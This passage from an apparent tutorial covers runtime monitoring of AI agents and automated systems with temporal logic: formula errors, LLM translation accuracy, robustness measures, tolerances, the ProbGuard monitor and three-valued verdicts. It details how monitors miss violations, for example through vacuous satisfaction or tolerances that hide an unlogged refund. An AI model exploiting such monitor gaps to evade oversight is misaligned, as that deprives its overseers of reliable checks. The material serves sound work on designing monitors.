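For the fourth requirement, let ledger(r, a) mean that the shop writes a ledger entry of a dollars for refund r, and states(r, a) that the agent gives the customer this amount. A plausible formula is

G ∀r ∀a (states(r, a) → O ledger(r, a))

Suppose a bookkeeper enters $45 for refund 17 at step 1 and corrects it to $40 at step 2. At step 3, the agent tells the customer that the refund is $45. The formula accepts this, because the ledger did once contain that amount. What matters is the latest entry, and "since" can express this:

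G ∀r ∀a (states(r, a) → (¬∃b (b ≠ a ∧ ledger(r, b))) S ledger(r, a))

In words, the ledger must contain an entry with the stated amount, and no entry with a different amount for the same refund may have followed it. The correction at step 2 breaks this condition, so the agent's message at step 3 violates the formula. An agent that never mentions an amount satisfies the formula. If the agent writes "about forty dollars", the shop also needs a numerical tolerance.

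### Objects in video frames

Identities matter as much in traffic as they do for refunds. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) reports that several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not settle on one class of object. The car therefore could not predict where the pedestrian would go. A test that scores each frame separately reveals little about this kind of failure.

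The trace of a perception system has one entry per video frame, and each entry is a set of objects. An object has an identity, which a tracking program assigns, and attributes such as a class, a confidence and a bounding box. In one example from Hekmatnejad and colleagues, an object has identity 2, class "cyclist" and confidence 0.57. STL can describe a fixed number of objects by giving each its own variables, but the number of objects in a street scene keeps changing. Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) therefore adds quantifiers over the objects in a frame. Spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL), which Hekmatnejad and colleagues introduce, also has operators for regions of space, such as the overlap of two bounding boxes.

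Suppose a tracked cyclist must remain classified as a cyclist for the next five frames. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

G ∀x@f. (class(x) = cyclist → G((frame − f ≤ 5 ∧ present(x)) → class(x) = cyclist))

The quantifier ∀x@f goes through the objects in the current frame and stores the frame's number in f. As the inner G moves to later frames, x keeps referring to the same identity, and frame − f is the number of frames that have passed. In a sequence from KITTI, a public dataset of driving videos, a detector classified someone as a cyclist in frames 0 and 1 and as a pedestrian in frame 2. With f = 0, the formula covers frames 0 to 5, which span only 0.2 seconds of this video, so the change in frame 2 violates it.

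A plausible but wrong formula requires only that *some* object be a cyclist in each of the next five frames:

G ∀x (class(x) = cyclist → G[1,5] ∃y class(y) = cyclist)

This formula is satisfied if a second cyclist stays in view, even though the first is now labelled a pedestrian. The same kind of error occurs when a formula accepts an approval for the wrong refund.

Without the condition present(x), every cyclist who rides out of the picture would violate the rule. Because of this condition, the rule does not cover cyclists whom the detector loses completely, so disappearance needs a separate rule. The formula is also satisfied if the tracker gives the reclassified cyclist a new identity, because the old object disappears and a new pedestrian appears. STPL's spatial operators can help by comparing the place where one object vanished with the place where the other appeared.

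Hekmatnejad and colleagues formulate a stricter requirement that a new object must receive a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. If this is too strict, they suggest accepting the right class in four out of five frames.

Another way to relax the rule is to apply it only to confident detections. A threshold of 0.8 would exempt a cyclist detected with confidence 0.57, but uncertain detections are probably the most likely to change class.

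*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor that checks formulas of this kind while a car is driving in a simulator. One formula uses a past-time operator to require that any object detected with confidence above 0.8, and not near the edge of the image, was also in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. This catches detections that flicker, but it could also raise an alarm when the detector correctly spots someone stepping out from behind a parked car, a scenario in the paper.

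A second formula is meant to ensure that objects move smoothly. In English, the requirement is that an object's bounding box overlaps its box in the previous frame by more than 30%. The formula as printed has this structure:

∀x, in the previous frame: ∃y (x = y → the boxes overlap enough)

Any *other* object in the previous frame makes x = y false, which makes the implication true. In a scene with two cars, either car could jump across the image without violating the formula. Replacing ∃y with ∀y fixes this. The simulated scenes contained between two and ten objects on average, so the printed formula could hardly ever fail. The experiments would not have revealed the problem, because they measured only computing time, which rose from about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects to about 600 with ten.

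### How well people read and write formulas

The slip in *PerceMon* is understandable, as even specialists often get formulas wrong. Greenman and colleagues began their study after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and nobody in the audience pointed it out. They gave short exercises to two groups of students taking a logic course and to 29 researchers who had worked with LTL. When translating English into LTL, both groups of students got 47% of their answers wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong. All three groups did better at explaining a given formula in English, with error rates of 23% and 24% for the students and 15% for the researchers.

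These rates are probably higher than in everyday work, because Greenman and colleagues picked the questions that had produced the most misconceptions in an earlier round. On the other hand, the formulas were about three lights on a panel or the parts of a toy-like locomotive, and were simpler than the ledger rule. Many participants also thought that "until" does not require its right-hand side to happen. Half of the students in the larger group made this mistake when reading formulas, as did nine of the eleven in the smaller group.

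Reviewing a specification is harder than reading a formula, since the reviewer has to consider every behaviour the specification allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 people, most of whom had little or no experience with formal methods. The participants saw the starting position of a simple game of capture the flag and an STL specification for the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

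On average, the participants were right 45% of the time. Random guessing among three answers would have scored 33%, and always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. The participants leaned towards approval. They usually recognised valid specifications, but were wrong more often than right about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Wrongly approving a specification is the worse error for a monitor, because a faulty rule lets violations through unnoticed.

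Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were very confident in their answers, and just as confident when they were wrong. Replacing the symbols with English text or a decision tree made no significant difference, although many participants preferred the text. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 earlier papers that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable. None had tested this on anyone other than their authors.

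### Translation by language models

A team without a logician will probably ask a language model to write the formulas. The model's measured accuracy depends heavily on whether one checks syntax or meaning, because a formula can have correct syntax and still express the wrong requirement, as all the wrong formulas above do.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a translation system that produced correct syntax in 93.7% of its outputs but a formula equivalent to the intended one in only 27.8%. *LTLGuard* (2026) improves small open models with grammar constraints and retrieved examples, and finds a similar gap for the weaker models. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) test more recent models.

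| Study | Translator | Correct syntax | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | The paper's own system | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B with all aids | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| *LTLGuard* | Qwen2.5-14B, best setting | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.2, twenty examples | Not given | 52% |
| Wang and colleagues | T5, trained on the task | Not given | About 98% |
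| Ye and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, English | Not given | 53% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the studies use different requirements and define correct meaning differently. Newer models are now available and may do better.

Surprisingly, T5, a much older and smaller model, did far better than GPT-5.2, probably because it had learned the benchmark's conventions during training, such as how to name propositions and interpret ambiguous wording. These conventions matter a great deal here. Wang and colleagues found 114 instructions that appear in the benchmark with conflicting reference formulas, so no single translation of any of these instructions can be right every time. The benchmark's equivalence test also covers only some logical rearrangements, so it may reject correct formulas.

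The results of Ye and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to translate requirements into STL. On English requirements, 51% of its formulas matched the reference, compared with 26% for Claude Opus 4.7. When people judged a sample of 100 formulas by meaning, both models scored 53%, so the small model's lead had come from writing formulas in the expected style. The requirements were demanding, and most involved calculations such as converting units.

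*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* is more optimistic, finding that current models often succeed within a few attempts if the trigger, response and scope are clear. The refund agent's deadline rule meets this condition. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call specification the bottleneck in making agents safe. They cite a rate of 24.8% to 34.2% correct translations, but this is for a language that describes planning problems, so it is only indirect evidence about temporal logic.

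Some of the models' errors change a formula very little. *RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a signal that must remain below 0.3 from one to three time units after a trigger. A trained model wrote F[1,3] instead of G[1,3], so a single moment below 0.3 would satisfy the formula. In another example, a car should brake if it is in reverse gear and its rear radar detects an obstacle. The model left out the gear condition, so its formula would also require the car to brake for an obstacle behind it while driving forwards.

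### Checks that catch wrong formulas

The simplest check is to run a formula on a few short traces whose correct verdicts are known. Each of the shop's wrong formulas gives the wrong verdict on some trace of at most seven steps. The person who supplies the traces does not need to know logic: a shop manager can easily say that paying out order 18 on the approval for order 17 is wrong. Greenman and colleagues suspect that participants would have avoided some of their errors if the exercises had also asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. Siu and colleagues recommend showing examples next to a specification, but neither study tested this.

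If there are several candidate formulas, a program can look for a trace that satisfies some but not others, and ask whether it is acceptable. For example, the trace request, refund, identity check violates G(refund → O verified) but satisfies G(refund → F verified), so someone who rejects it rules out the second formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses such questions to learn a formula, and can restrict them to traces that are possible in the system's environment.

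Translating a formula back into English also helps. Xiao and colleagues do this so that a person can review formulas that a language model has written. Their method would quickly expose the error in G(verified → F refund), which becomes "every identity check is eventually followed by a refund". It is less reliable at catching a missing "always", because request → F[0,3] reply naturally translates to "if the customer makes a request, the agent replies within three steps", which sounds exactly like the requirement.

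Wang and colleagues automated this check. One language model translates the formula back, and another compares the result with the original instruction. They combined this comparison with a measure of agreement among five translations of the same instruction. For STL formulas from GPT-5.2, 77.8% of the translations were wrong when the five disagreed, but 37.5% were still wrong when they agreed. Given one wrong and one correct translation, the combined score rated the wrong one as more suspicious 70.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

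The system can use the score to decide which formulas to accept. When Wang and colleagues limited accepted errors to 10% of all instructions, the system accepted 34.7% of the formulas. Because the limit is a share of all instructions, up to about 29% of the accepted formulas (10/34.7) could be wrong.

Logical tests need neither examples nor a second model. A program can check whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace satisfies it. This catches errors such as G X reply, which no finite trace can satisfy because the last step has no next one. But most wrong formulas are satisfiable. A common mistake among Greenman and colleagues' participants, (G red) U ¬red, holds on any trace that starts with the red light off. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, 86.2% of the outputs had correct syntax, were satisfiable and were not trivial, but 27.8% had the right meaning, so at least 58% of all outputs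 passed every test and were wrong.

Logical tests are more useful for finding conflicts between rules. Xiao and colleagues check whether all the rules in a collection can be satisfied together and, if not, look for the smallest sets of rules that conflict. Such a test can miss conflicts between rules that begin with "if". Suppose the shop adds a fraud rule, G(request → G[0,4] ¬reply), which forbids any reply at the step of a request and the four steps after it. This contradicts the three-step deadline, but a conversation without requests satisfies both rules, so the test finds no conflict. Adding the condition F request excludes such conversations. No trace can then satisfy all three formulas, so the test detects the conflict before the agent serves any customers.

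## Tolerances in value, time, frequency and probability

The ledger rule requires the exact amount, so an agent that tells a customer "about forty dollars" violates it if the ledger contains $39.80. Most shops would accept that rounding, and many would accept an occasional late reply. A tolerance is a stated amount of deviation that still counts as satisfying a requirement. Labelling errors are another reason to have tolerances, because they cause many traces to fail a strict "always" rule even though the system did nothing wrong.

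A tolerance can apply to a value, to time, to the share of steps or to the share of runs. Suppose a trained controller moves a robot arm along a planned path, and the trace records the arm's distance from the path at each step. The proposition *ok* means that this distance is at most ε = 0.05 metres.

| Tolerance | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The error never exceeds 5 cm | G(error ≤ 0.05) |
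| Time | After any larger error, the arm recovers within b steps | G(¬ok → F[0,b] ok) |
| Frequency | The error is at most 5 cm on at least 80% of steps | Q≥80% ok |
| Probability | In at least 95% of runs, the error never exceeds 5 cm | P≥95% [G ok] |

A value tolerance could let the refund agent state an amount that differs from the ledger by up to $1. The agent's three-step reply deadline is a time tolerance. Requiring the right class for a cyclist in only four out of five video frames is a frequency tolerance. A probability tolerance suits a household robot that occasionally makes mistakes but should very rarely leave a lit stove unattended.

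The operators Q and P are not part of LTL. P comes from probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which sets bounds on the probability that a run has some property. Tomita, Hagihara and Yonezaki added Q in *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking* (2011) because PCTL cannot express that a condition holds at more than 80% of the time points in a run.

These tolerances are not interchangeable. Tomita and colleagues contrast "x equals 10 at more than 80% of the time points" with "x always lies between 8 and 12". A signal that equals 10 except for a brief jump to 1,000 satisfies only the first requirement, while a signal that stays at 9 satisfies only the second.

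Time and frequency tolerances also differ. An arm that is off the path at every other step always recovers within one step but is on the path only half the time. An arm that spends 20 consecutive steps out of 100 off the path meets the 80% requirement but takes 20 steps to recover.

### 95% of steps and 95% of runs

Suppose two controllers each complete 100 runs of 100 steps. Controller A is off the path for five steps in every run. Controller B stays on the path throughout 95 runs and is off it throughout the other five.

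| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that are ok, all runs together | 95% | 95% |
| Runs with at least 95% of steps ok | 100% | 95% |
| Runs with every step ok | 0% | 95% |

Only controller B satisfies P≥95% [G ok], and only controller A satisfies Q≥95% ok in every run. Both have the same share of good steps over all runs, so reporting only this figure hides the difference. A shop might prefer an agent like A if errors are clumsy greetings, and one like B if a single error spoils the conversation.

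Controller A is an extreme case, but independent errors lead to nearly the same result. If each step has a 5% chance of being bad, only about 0.6% (0.95^100) of 100-step runs have no bad step.

A probability tolerance also depends on run length. If each step has an independent 0.1% risk of a violation, about 90% of 100-step runs are free of violations, but only about 37% of 1,000-step runs are. A requirement such as "95% of runs are safe" therefore needs to include the run length.

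The probability of an event at each step also differs from its frequency within a run. Antonelli, Buda and colleagues (2026), in *A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events*, use the example of an image generator that should produce equal numbers of male and female engineers in a series of six pictures. If it draws a man with probability 75%, it produces exactly three of each about 13% of the time. Even a generator that draws each with probability 50% does so only 31% of the time, so someone who wants a balanced set of six has to constrain the set itself.

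### Robustness on a five-step trace

A true-or-false verdict does not distinguish an error of 5.1 cm from one of 5 metres. STL therefore has a second way to evaluate a formula, which yields a number called robustness. A positive number means that the trace satisfies the formula and a negative number that it violates it. The rules build this number up from the thresholds, as set out in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) and, for "until", by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*. Writing ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at step t:

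- Thresholds: ρ(x ≥ c, t) = x(t) − c, and ρ(x ≤ c, t) = c − x(t).
- Negation: ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t).
- "And": ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) is the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t).
- "Or": ρ(φ ∨ ψ, t) is the larger of the two.
- "Always": ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) is the smallest value of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b.
- "Eventually": ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) is the largest value of ρ(φ, t′) over the same steps.
- "Until": for each t′ from t+a to t+b, take the smallest of ρ(ψ, t′) and all values of ρ(φ, t″) from step t up to but not including t′. The largest of these results is ρ(φ U[a,b] ψ, t).

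Suppose the arm's errors over five steps are 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01 metres. The table's third column shows the robustness of error ≤ 0.05 at each step. The last column shows the robustness of F[0,1](error ≤ 0.05), which means "within 0.05 metres now or at the next step". This robustness is the larger of the current margin and the next one.

| Step | Error | 0.05 − error | Now or at the next step |
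|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | – |

The robustness of "always within ε" is the smallest value in the third column, −0.02, so the trace violates it. The trace satisfies "within ε on at least 80% of steps" because four of the five steps are within ε. "At each of the first four steps, within ε now or at the next step" is written G[0,3] F[0,1](error ≤ 0.05). Its robustness is the smallest value in the last column, 0.01, so the trace satisfies it.

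That 0.01 comes from step 1, where the error was 0.01 below the tolerance. The arm was off the path at step 2, so if the error at step 1 had been more than 0.01 higher, the arm would have been off the path for two steps in a row.

The rule for "until" can also give a surprising margin. The trace violates "the error stays within 0.05 until it is at most 0.015" because the error reaches 0.07 before it first drops to 0.015 or less. However, the robustness is only −0.005, because lowering the first error by 0.005, from 0.02 to 0.015, would satisfy the right-hand side immediately.

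Chen and colleagues prove that the verdict stays the same if every threshold margin changes by less than the absolute value of the robustness. The true distance to a different verdict can be larger, as *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) notes. For example, every trace satisfies "error ≤ 0.05 or error > 0.05", but the robustness is only 0.01 when the error is 0.04.

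A formula with a robustness of exactly zero may be satisfied or violated. An error of exactly 0.05 satisfies error ≤ 0.05 but violates error < 0.05, and the robustness is 0 in both cases. Chen and colleagues state that every satisfied formula has positive robustness, but their thresholds use ≥, so a formula can be satisfied with zero robustness.

### When one step decides the value

The most common objection to robustness is that a single extreme step determines it. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) proposes averages instead of minima and maxima. It first scales all signals to the range from −1 to 1 and halves the threshold margins. If a trace violates an "always" formula, its score is the average margin over all steps, with positive margins counted as zero. If the trace satisfies the formula, the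 score is calculated by adding 1 to each margin, taking the geometric mean and subtracting 1. In both cases, the sign of the score still shows whether the trace satisfies the formula.

Chen and colleagues instead add an operator to the logic. C^τ φ means that φ holds on at least τ steps of an interval, and its robustness is the τ-th largest margin. With τ = 1 this is "eventually", and with τ equal to the number of steps it is "always". The arm's trace has margins 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and −0.02 in descending order, so its robustness for "at least four of the five steps" is the fourth, 0.01.

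Here are the three scores for the arm's trace and two others, treating the errors as already scaled:

| Errors | "Always", standard | "Always", averaged | Four of five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.03, 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.002 | 0.01 |
| 0.07 at every step | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| 0.02, 0.04, 0.15, 0.03, 0.01 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Standard robustness gives the first two traces the same score, although one has a single bad step and the other has five. The average gives them different scores, but it can give five small errors the same score as one large one. The count gives the first and third traces the same score, and that score would still be 0.01 if the worst error were 7 metres.

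Averaging also makes a failure count for less as the trace gets longer. One error of 0.07 gives an average of −0.002 over five steps but −0.00001 over 1,000.

The average also no longer shows how close the trace came to a violation. An arm with an error of 0.01 at every step scores 0.02. An arm with an error of 0.049 at the first step and none afterwards also scores 0.02, to two decimal places. The first arm could drift almost 4 cm further without breaking the rule, whereas the second would break it with an extra 1.1 mm of error at the first step. For a disturbance that hits the worst step, the standard margin matters, although Mehdipour and colleagues present their score as a better margin against disturbances.

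Another variant replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations, because optimisation methods that follow gradients work poorly with sharp corners. For the maximum, the usual approximation is

(1/β) ln(e^(βa₁) + … + e^(βaₘ))

where a larger β makes it more accurate. This can get the sign wrong. If "eventually" covers two steps, both with a margin of −0.01, the trace violates the formula. With β = 10, the approximation gives about +0.06. A monitor that uses it must therefore demand a score above some positive threshold before it reports "satisfied".

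Smoothing does not solve the problem of partial progress either. If a robot arm violates two requirements with margins of −0.05 and −0.02, repairing the smaller violation leaves the minimum at −0.05. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) compares six robustness measures. The three that average reward such progress, while standard robustness and two smooth versions do not. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, found fundamental limits on combining the properties that help learning algorithms, so no measure is likely to have every desirable feature.

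For monitoring, it seems best to keep the standard margin and report the number of bad steps next to it, because a person reading the monitor's output can use both numbers, whereas an optimiser needs a single one.

### Margins in different units

Suppose the refund agent must state an amount within $1 of the ledger and reply within 30 seconds. In one conversation it is 80 cents off and takes 25 seconds, which leaves margins of $0.20 and 5 seconds. The robustness of the two requirements together is the smaller number, 0.20, so the amount appears to be the critical requirement. If the shop records amounts in cents, the margins are 20 and 5, and the reply time appears critical instead, even though the agent's behaviour is the same.

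The choice of units affects the size of the robustness but not its sign, because a minimum is positive exactly when all its parts are. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) notes that a value combining different units has no direct physical meaning, and suggests dividing each quantity by its known operating range. If we divide by the tolerances in the example instead, the agent has 20% of the amount tolerance left and about 17% of the time tolerance, so the reply time is slightly more critical whatever the currency unit. However, someone has to decide that 20% of a dollar matters as much as 20% of 30 seconds, and loosening a tolerance changes the comparison.

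Scaling can mislead if every part of a formula is divided by the same number. In an example from *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), a requirement covers a car's speed and its engine's revolutions per minute. The speed determines the robustness, which is 45. Dividing this by 2,100, a figure that reflects the much larger range of the engine's values, gives about 0.02, which looks like a near miss even though the speed is very far from its limit. The paper's solution is to divide by the range of whichever part of the formula determined the robustness.

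*Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) applies tanh to each margin, which compresses it to between −1 and 1. For signals that typically stay between −3 and 3, the thresholds x ≥ 10 and x ≥ 10,000,000 are equally unreachable, but their margins differ by a factor of about a million. After compression, both margins are almost exactly −1. This helps when training a model on robustness values, but it removes the difference between a bad failure and a catastrophic one.

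Applying tanh also does not correct for differences in units. Because tanh is increasing and symmetric around zero, applying it to every margin gives the same result as applying it once to the final robustness, so the same requirement still determines the value.

Sometimes the margin measures the system's surroundings rather than the system. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, consider a rule that a grant signal must reach 3 within five time units whenever a request signal reaches 3. In one trace the request signal peaks at 2, so no grant is required, but the robustness is +1. In another, the grant signal falls short by 2 after a request, but the robustness is −1 because the request exceeded its threshold by only 1, and weakening it would have been the smallest change that satisfied the rule. The paper's monitoring tool can hold the inputs fixed and measure only the outputs.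 The first trace then has a robustness of +∞, because it contains no request to respond to, and the second has −2. This option requires an engineer to classify each variable as an input or an output.

For propositions without numerical values, such as *logged*, a margin in time is more informative. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) uses such a margin, called time robustness. If a log entry is due within five steps of the refund and the agent writes it after two, the entry could come three steps later without breaking the rule. Steps and metres are different units, so this margin belongs in a separate component of the satisfaction vector.

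### Which tolerances LTL can express

Plain LTL can express a value tolerance if the labelling function evaluates the comparison. For example, "error ≤ 0.05" becomes the atomic proposition *ok*, although the size of the margin is lost. Plain LTL can also express a time tolerance with a fixed number of steps, because F[0,b] abbreviates a combination of "next" operators. *SoK* gives the example of an alarm that must sound within k steps of a drift in the data, which a past-time formula can express.

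A frequency tolerance is awkward to write in LTL, even over a short window. "At least four of these five steps are ok" means that every step is ok in at least one of the five possible combinations of four steps, and an LTL formula can list all five. For "at least 95 of these 100 steps", the list would contain about 75 million combinations. Chen and colleagues write that STL cannot express such requirements at all. That claim is too strong for the discrete traces they use, because such a list always exists, but their C operator replaces the list with a single symbol.

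No LTL formula can express "at least 80% of steps" if the length of the trace is not fixed. Every LTL formula corresponds to a finite-state machine, and a fixed number of states cannot store a count that may grow without limit. A program with one counter can check the requirement by adding 1 for every good step, subtracting 4 for every bad one and testing whether the final total is at least 0. On the arm's trace the running total is 1, 2, −2, −1, 0, so the trace just passes, but it would fail a requirement of *more than* 80%.

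Other quantities need more memory. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) shows that an exact monitor for a server's longest response time needs two counters, one for the current wait and one for the longest so far. The paper's monitor for the average response time uses three counters and division. A finite-state monitor can only approximate the longest time from below, because it stops counting when it runs out of states. That is enough to check a deadline of three steps, but not to report that a customer waited for 400 steps.

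Frequency tolerances take little computation to monitor, but they make specifications harder to analyse. Frequency LTL extends LTL with a frequency version of "until". Antonelli and colleagues report in their survey of related logics that no algorithm can decide, for every Frequency LTL formula, whether any trace satisfies it. If a team uses the full logic, no program is guaranteed to find every conflict between its rules. The problem is decidable for restricted formulas, such as those that neither nest frequency operators nor put them under a negation.

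LTL also cannot express a probability tolerance, because an LTL formula is true or false of a single trace, while the tolerance applies to the share of runs that satisfy the formula. One can estimate this share, with some statistical uncertainty, by monitoring many runs and counting those that satisfy the formula. Alternatively, one can calculate it from a probabilistic model of the system, which also allows predictions during a run.

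### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. One of its examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An ordinary monitor reports the violation after the ten minutes are over. ProbGuard is meant to intervene earlier, when a violation has become too likely.

ProbGuard first reduces each state in a set of recorded runs to a few true-or-false properties, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It then counts how often each state follows another. A state with the stove on followed "stove off, agent in the kitchen" in 31 of 184 cases, so this transition gets a probability of about 17%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. During a run, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the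 agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

The threshold is a probability tolerance, and it has a large effect on how useful the agent is. These are the results for household tasks, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
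| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, at least 87% of runs ended with neither a violation nor a completed task. Warnings preserved most of the agent's usefulness but left more than five times as many unsafe runs as stopping the agent did.

In a driving simulator, a stricter threshold θ gave earlier warnings but more false alarms. In one scenario that ended in a collision, the warning came 12.6 seconds ahead with θ = 0.3 and 38.7 seconds ahead with θ = 0.7. On runs that stayed safe, the monitor gave no false alarms with θ = 0.3, but it gave them on 75% of runs with θ = 0.5 and on every run with θ = 0.7.

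Wang, Poskitt and colleagues call ProbGuard's probabilities well calibrated, but the false-alarm rates cast doubt on this. If the probabilities were accurate, runs in which the chance of staying safe fell below 50% would end in a violation more often than not. Because 75% of safe runs trigger false alarms, this would require more than 43% of all runs to end in a violation. Such a rate may occur in scenarios designed to provoke accidents, but hardly in ordinary traffic. *SoK* lists poor calibration as a typical way in which probability bounds fail.

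Each chain was also based on only 30 runs. According to the paper's analysis, estimating the true value to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 runs for the driving scenarios. Even those numbers assume that the states are suitably chosen. If the only time-related property is "away for at least ten minutes", the chain treats an agent that left one minute ago the same as one that left nine minutes ago. For traffic rules with deadlines, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a countdown to the state.

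ProbGuard's threshold has one advantage over a robustness threshold, because a probability means the same thing for speeds and distances. One cannot tell from a robustness value alone whether it is strict or lenient. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues compare ProbGuard with REDriver, a tool that warns when robustness falls below a fixed value. With that value set to 0.4, REDriver gave no advance warning in two scenarios in which ProbGuard warned more than 13 seconds ahead. With it set to 1.2, REDriver matched ProbGuard's 15.8 seconds in one of them.

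### Choosing a tolerance

Where possible, the harm from a deviation should determine the tolerance. An electrical standard that Chen and colleagues use as an example, IEEE 1547, limits how long a small power source may push the voltage on the grid too high. The limits apply to every one-minute window and get stricter as the voltage rises:

| Voltage, as a multiple of the normal peak | Maximum time per minute |
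|---|---|
| Above 1.3 | 16 ms |
| Above 1.4 | 3 ms |
| Above 1.7 | 1.6 ms |
| Above 2.0 | Never |

A simpler rule, such as "below 1.3 for 99.9% of the time", allows 60 milliseconds per minute at any voltage, including one that destroys equipment. The standard avoids this by combining frequency tolerances with a hard limit on the value.

Maler and Ničković combine a hard limit with a time tolerance in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*. The absolute value of a signal must always stay below 6. After a trigger, it must fall below 1 within 600 time units and then stay below 1 for at least 300. This gives the circuit time to settle, but the limit of 6 still applies during that time.

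The robot arm could have a similar rule, with an error of at most 0.05 on four of five steps and never more than 0.10. The original trace, whose worst error is 0.07, passes. If that error were 0.15, the trace would fail, although it would still meet the four-of-five condition.

The labels' error rate sets a lower limit on useful tolerances. In the earlier insult example, independent labelling errors at 1% of steps made the strict rule fail 63% of faultless 100-step traces. The rule "At least 95% of messages contain no insult" would fail only about 0.05% of them, but an agent that insults the customer three times would usually pass too. If the shop cares about every insult, it should improve the labels or have a person check the flagged messages, because a tolerance allows real insults as well as labelling errors.

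A frequency tolerance can also hide a failure by counting steps where the requirement holds trivially. Suppose the shop requires refund → F[0,1] logged to hold on at least 95% of steps. An agent issues one refund in a 100-step conversation and never logs it. The implication is true at the 99 steps without a refund, so the agent scores 99%. The operator Q of Tomita and colleagues has a conditional form that counts only the steps at which a given condition holds. If the condition is that a refund occurs, the agent scores 0%. The conditional form counts as true when there are no refunds, so someone still has to check how many there were.

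A tolerance for late replies is easier to defend if it is based on how long customers are willing to wait than if it is set so that the current system just meets it. If an agent replies on time in 93% of cases, a requirement of 90% produces no alarms, but it mostly describes the agent's past behaviour.

Applying one tolerance to different kinds of failure is even riskier. "At least 99% of messages are appropriate" allows one bad message in 100, whether it is a cold greeting or contains another customer's card number. The shop can avoid this by using two rules, one that sets a frequency tolerance for greetings and another, G ¬card_number, that allows no exceptions. A program can recognise card numbers fairly reliably because they have a fixed format, so the strict rule should not cause many false alarms.

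## Verdicts on traces that have not ended

Once a conversation is over, a monitor can check the rule against revealing card numbers, G ¬card_number, by going through every step. During the conversation, the monitor has only the steps so far. If the agent has already revealed a card number, the monitor can report a violation immediately, because nothing the agent does later can undo it. Otherwise, the monitor can't yet report that the rule is satisfied, because the agent might still reveal a card number in its next message.

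Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart proposed three verdicts for this situation in 2006. Their semantics, LTL₃, considers all the infinite sequences of labels that could follow the trace so far:

- The verdict is "satisfied" if every continuation satisfies the formula.
- It is "violated" if no continuation does.
- It is "undecided" if some continuations satisfy the formula and others don't.

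The first two verdicts are permanent, as the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove. Each new step only rules out continuations, so if all of them satisfied the formula before, all the remaining ones still do. "Undecided" is the best verdict that G ¬card_number can get, because however long the agent has avoided outputting a card number, some continuation contains one.

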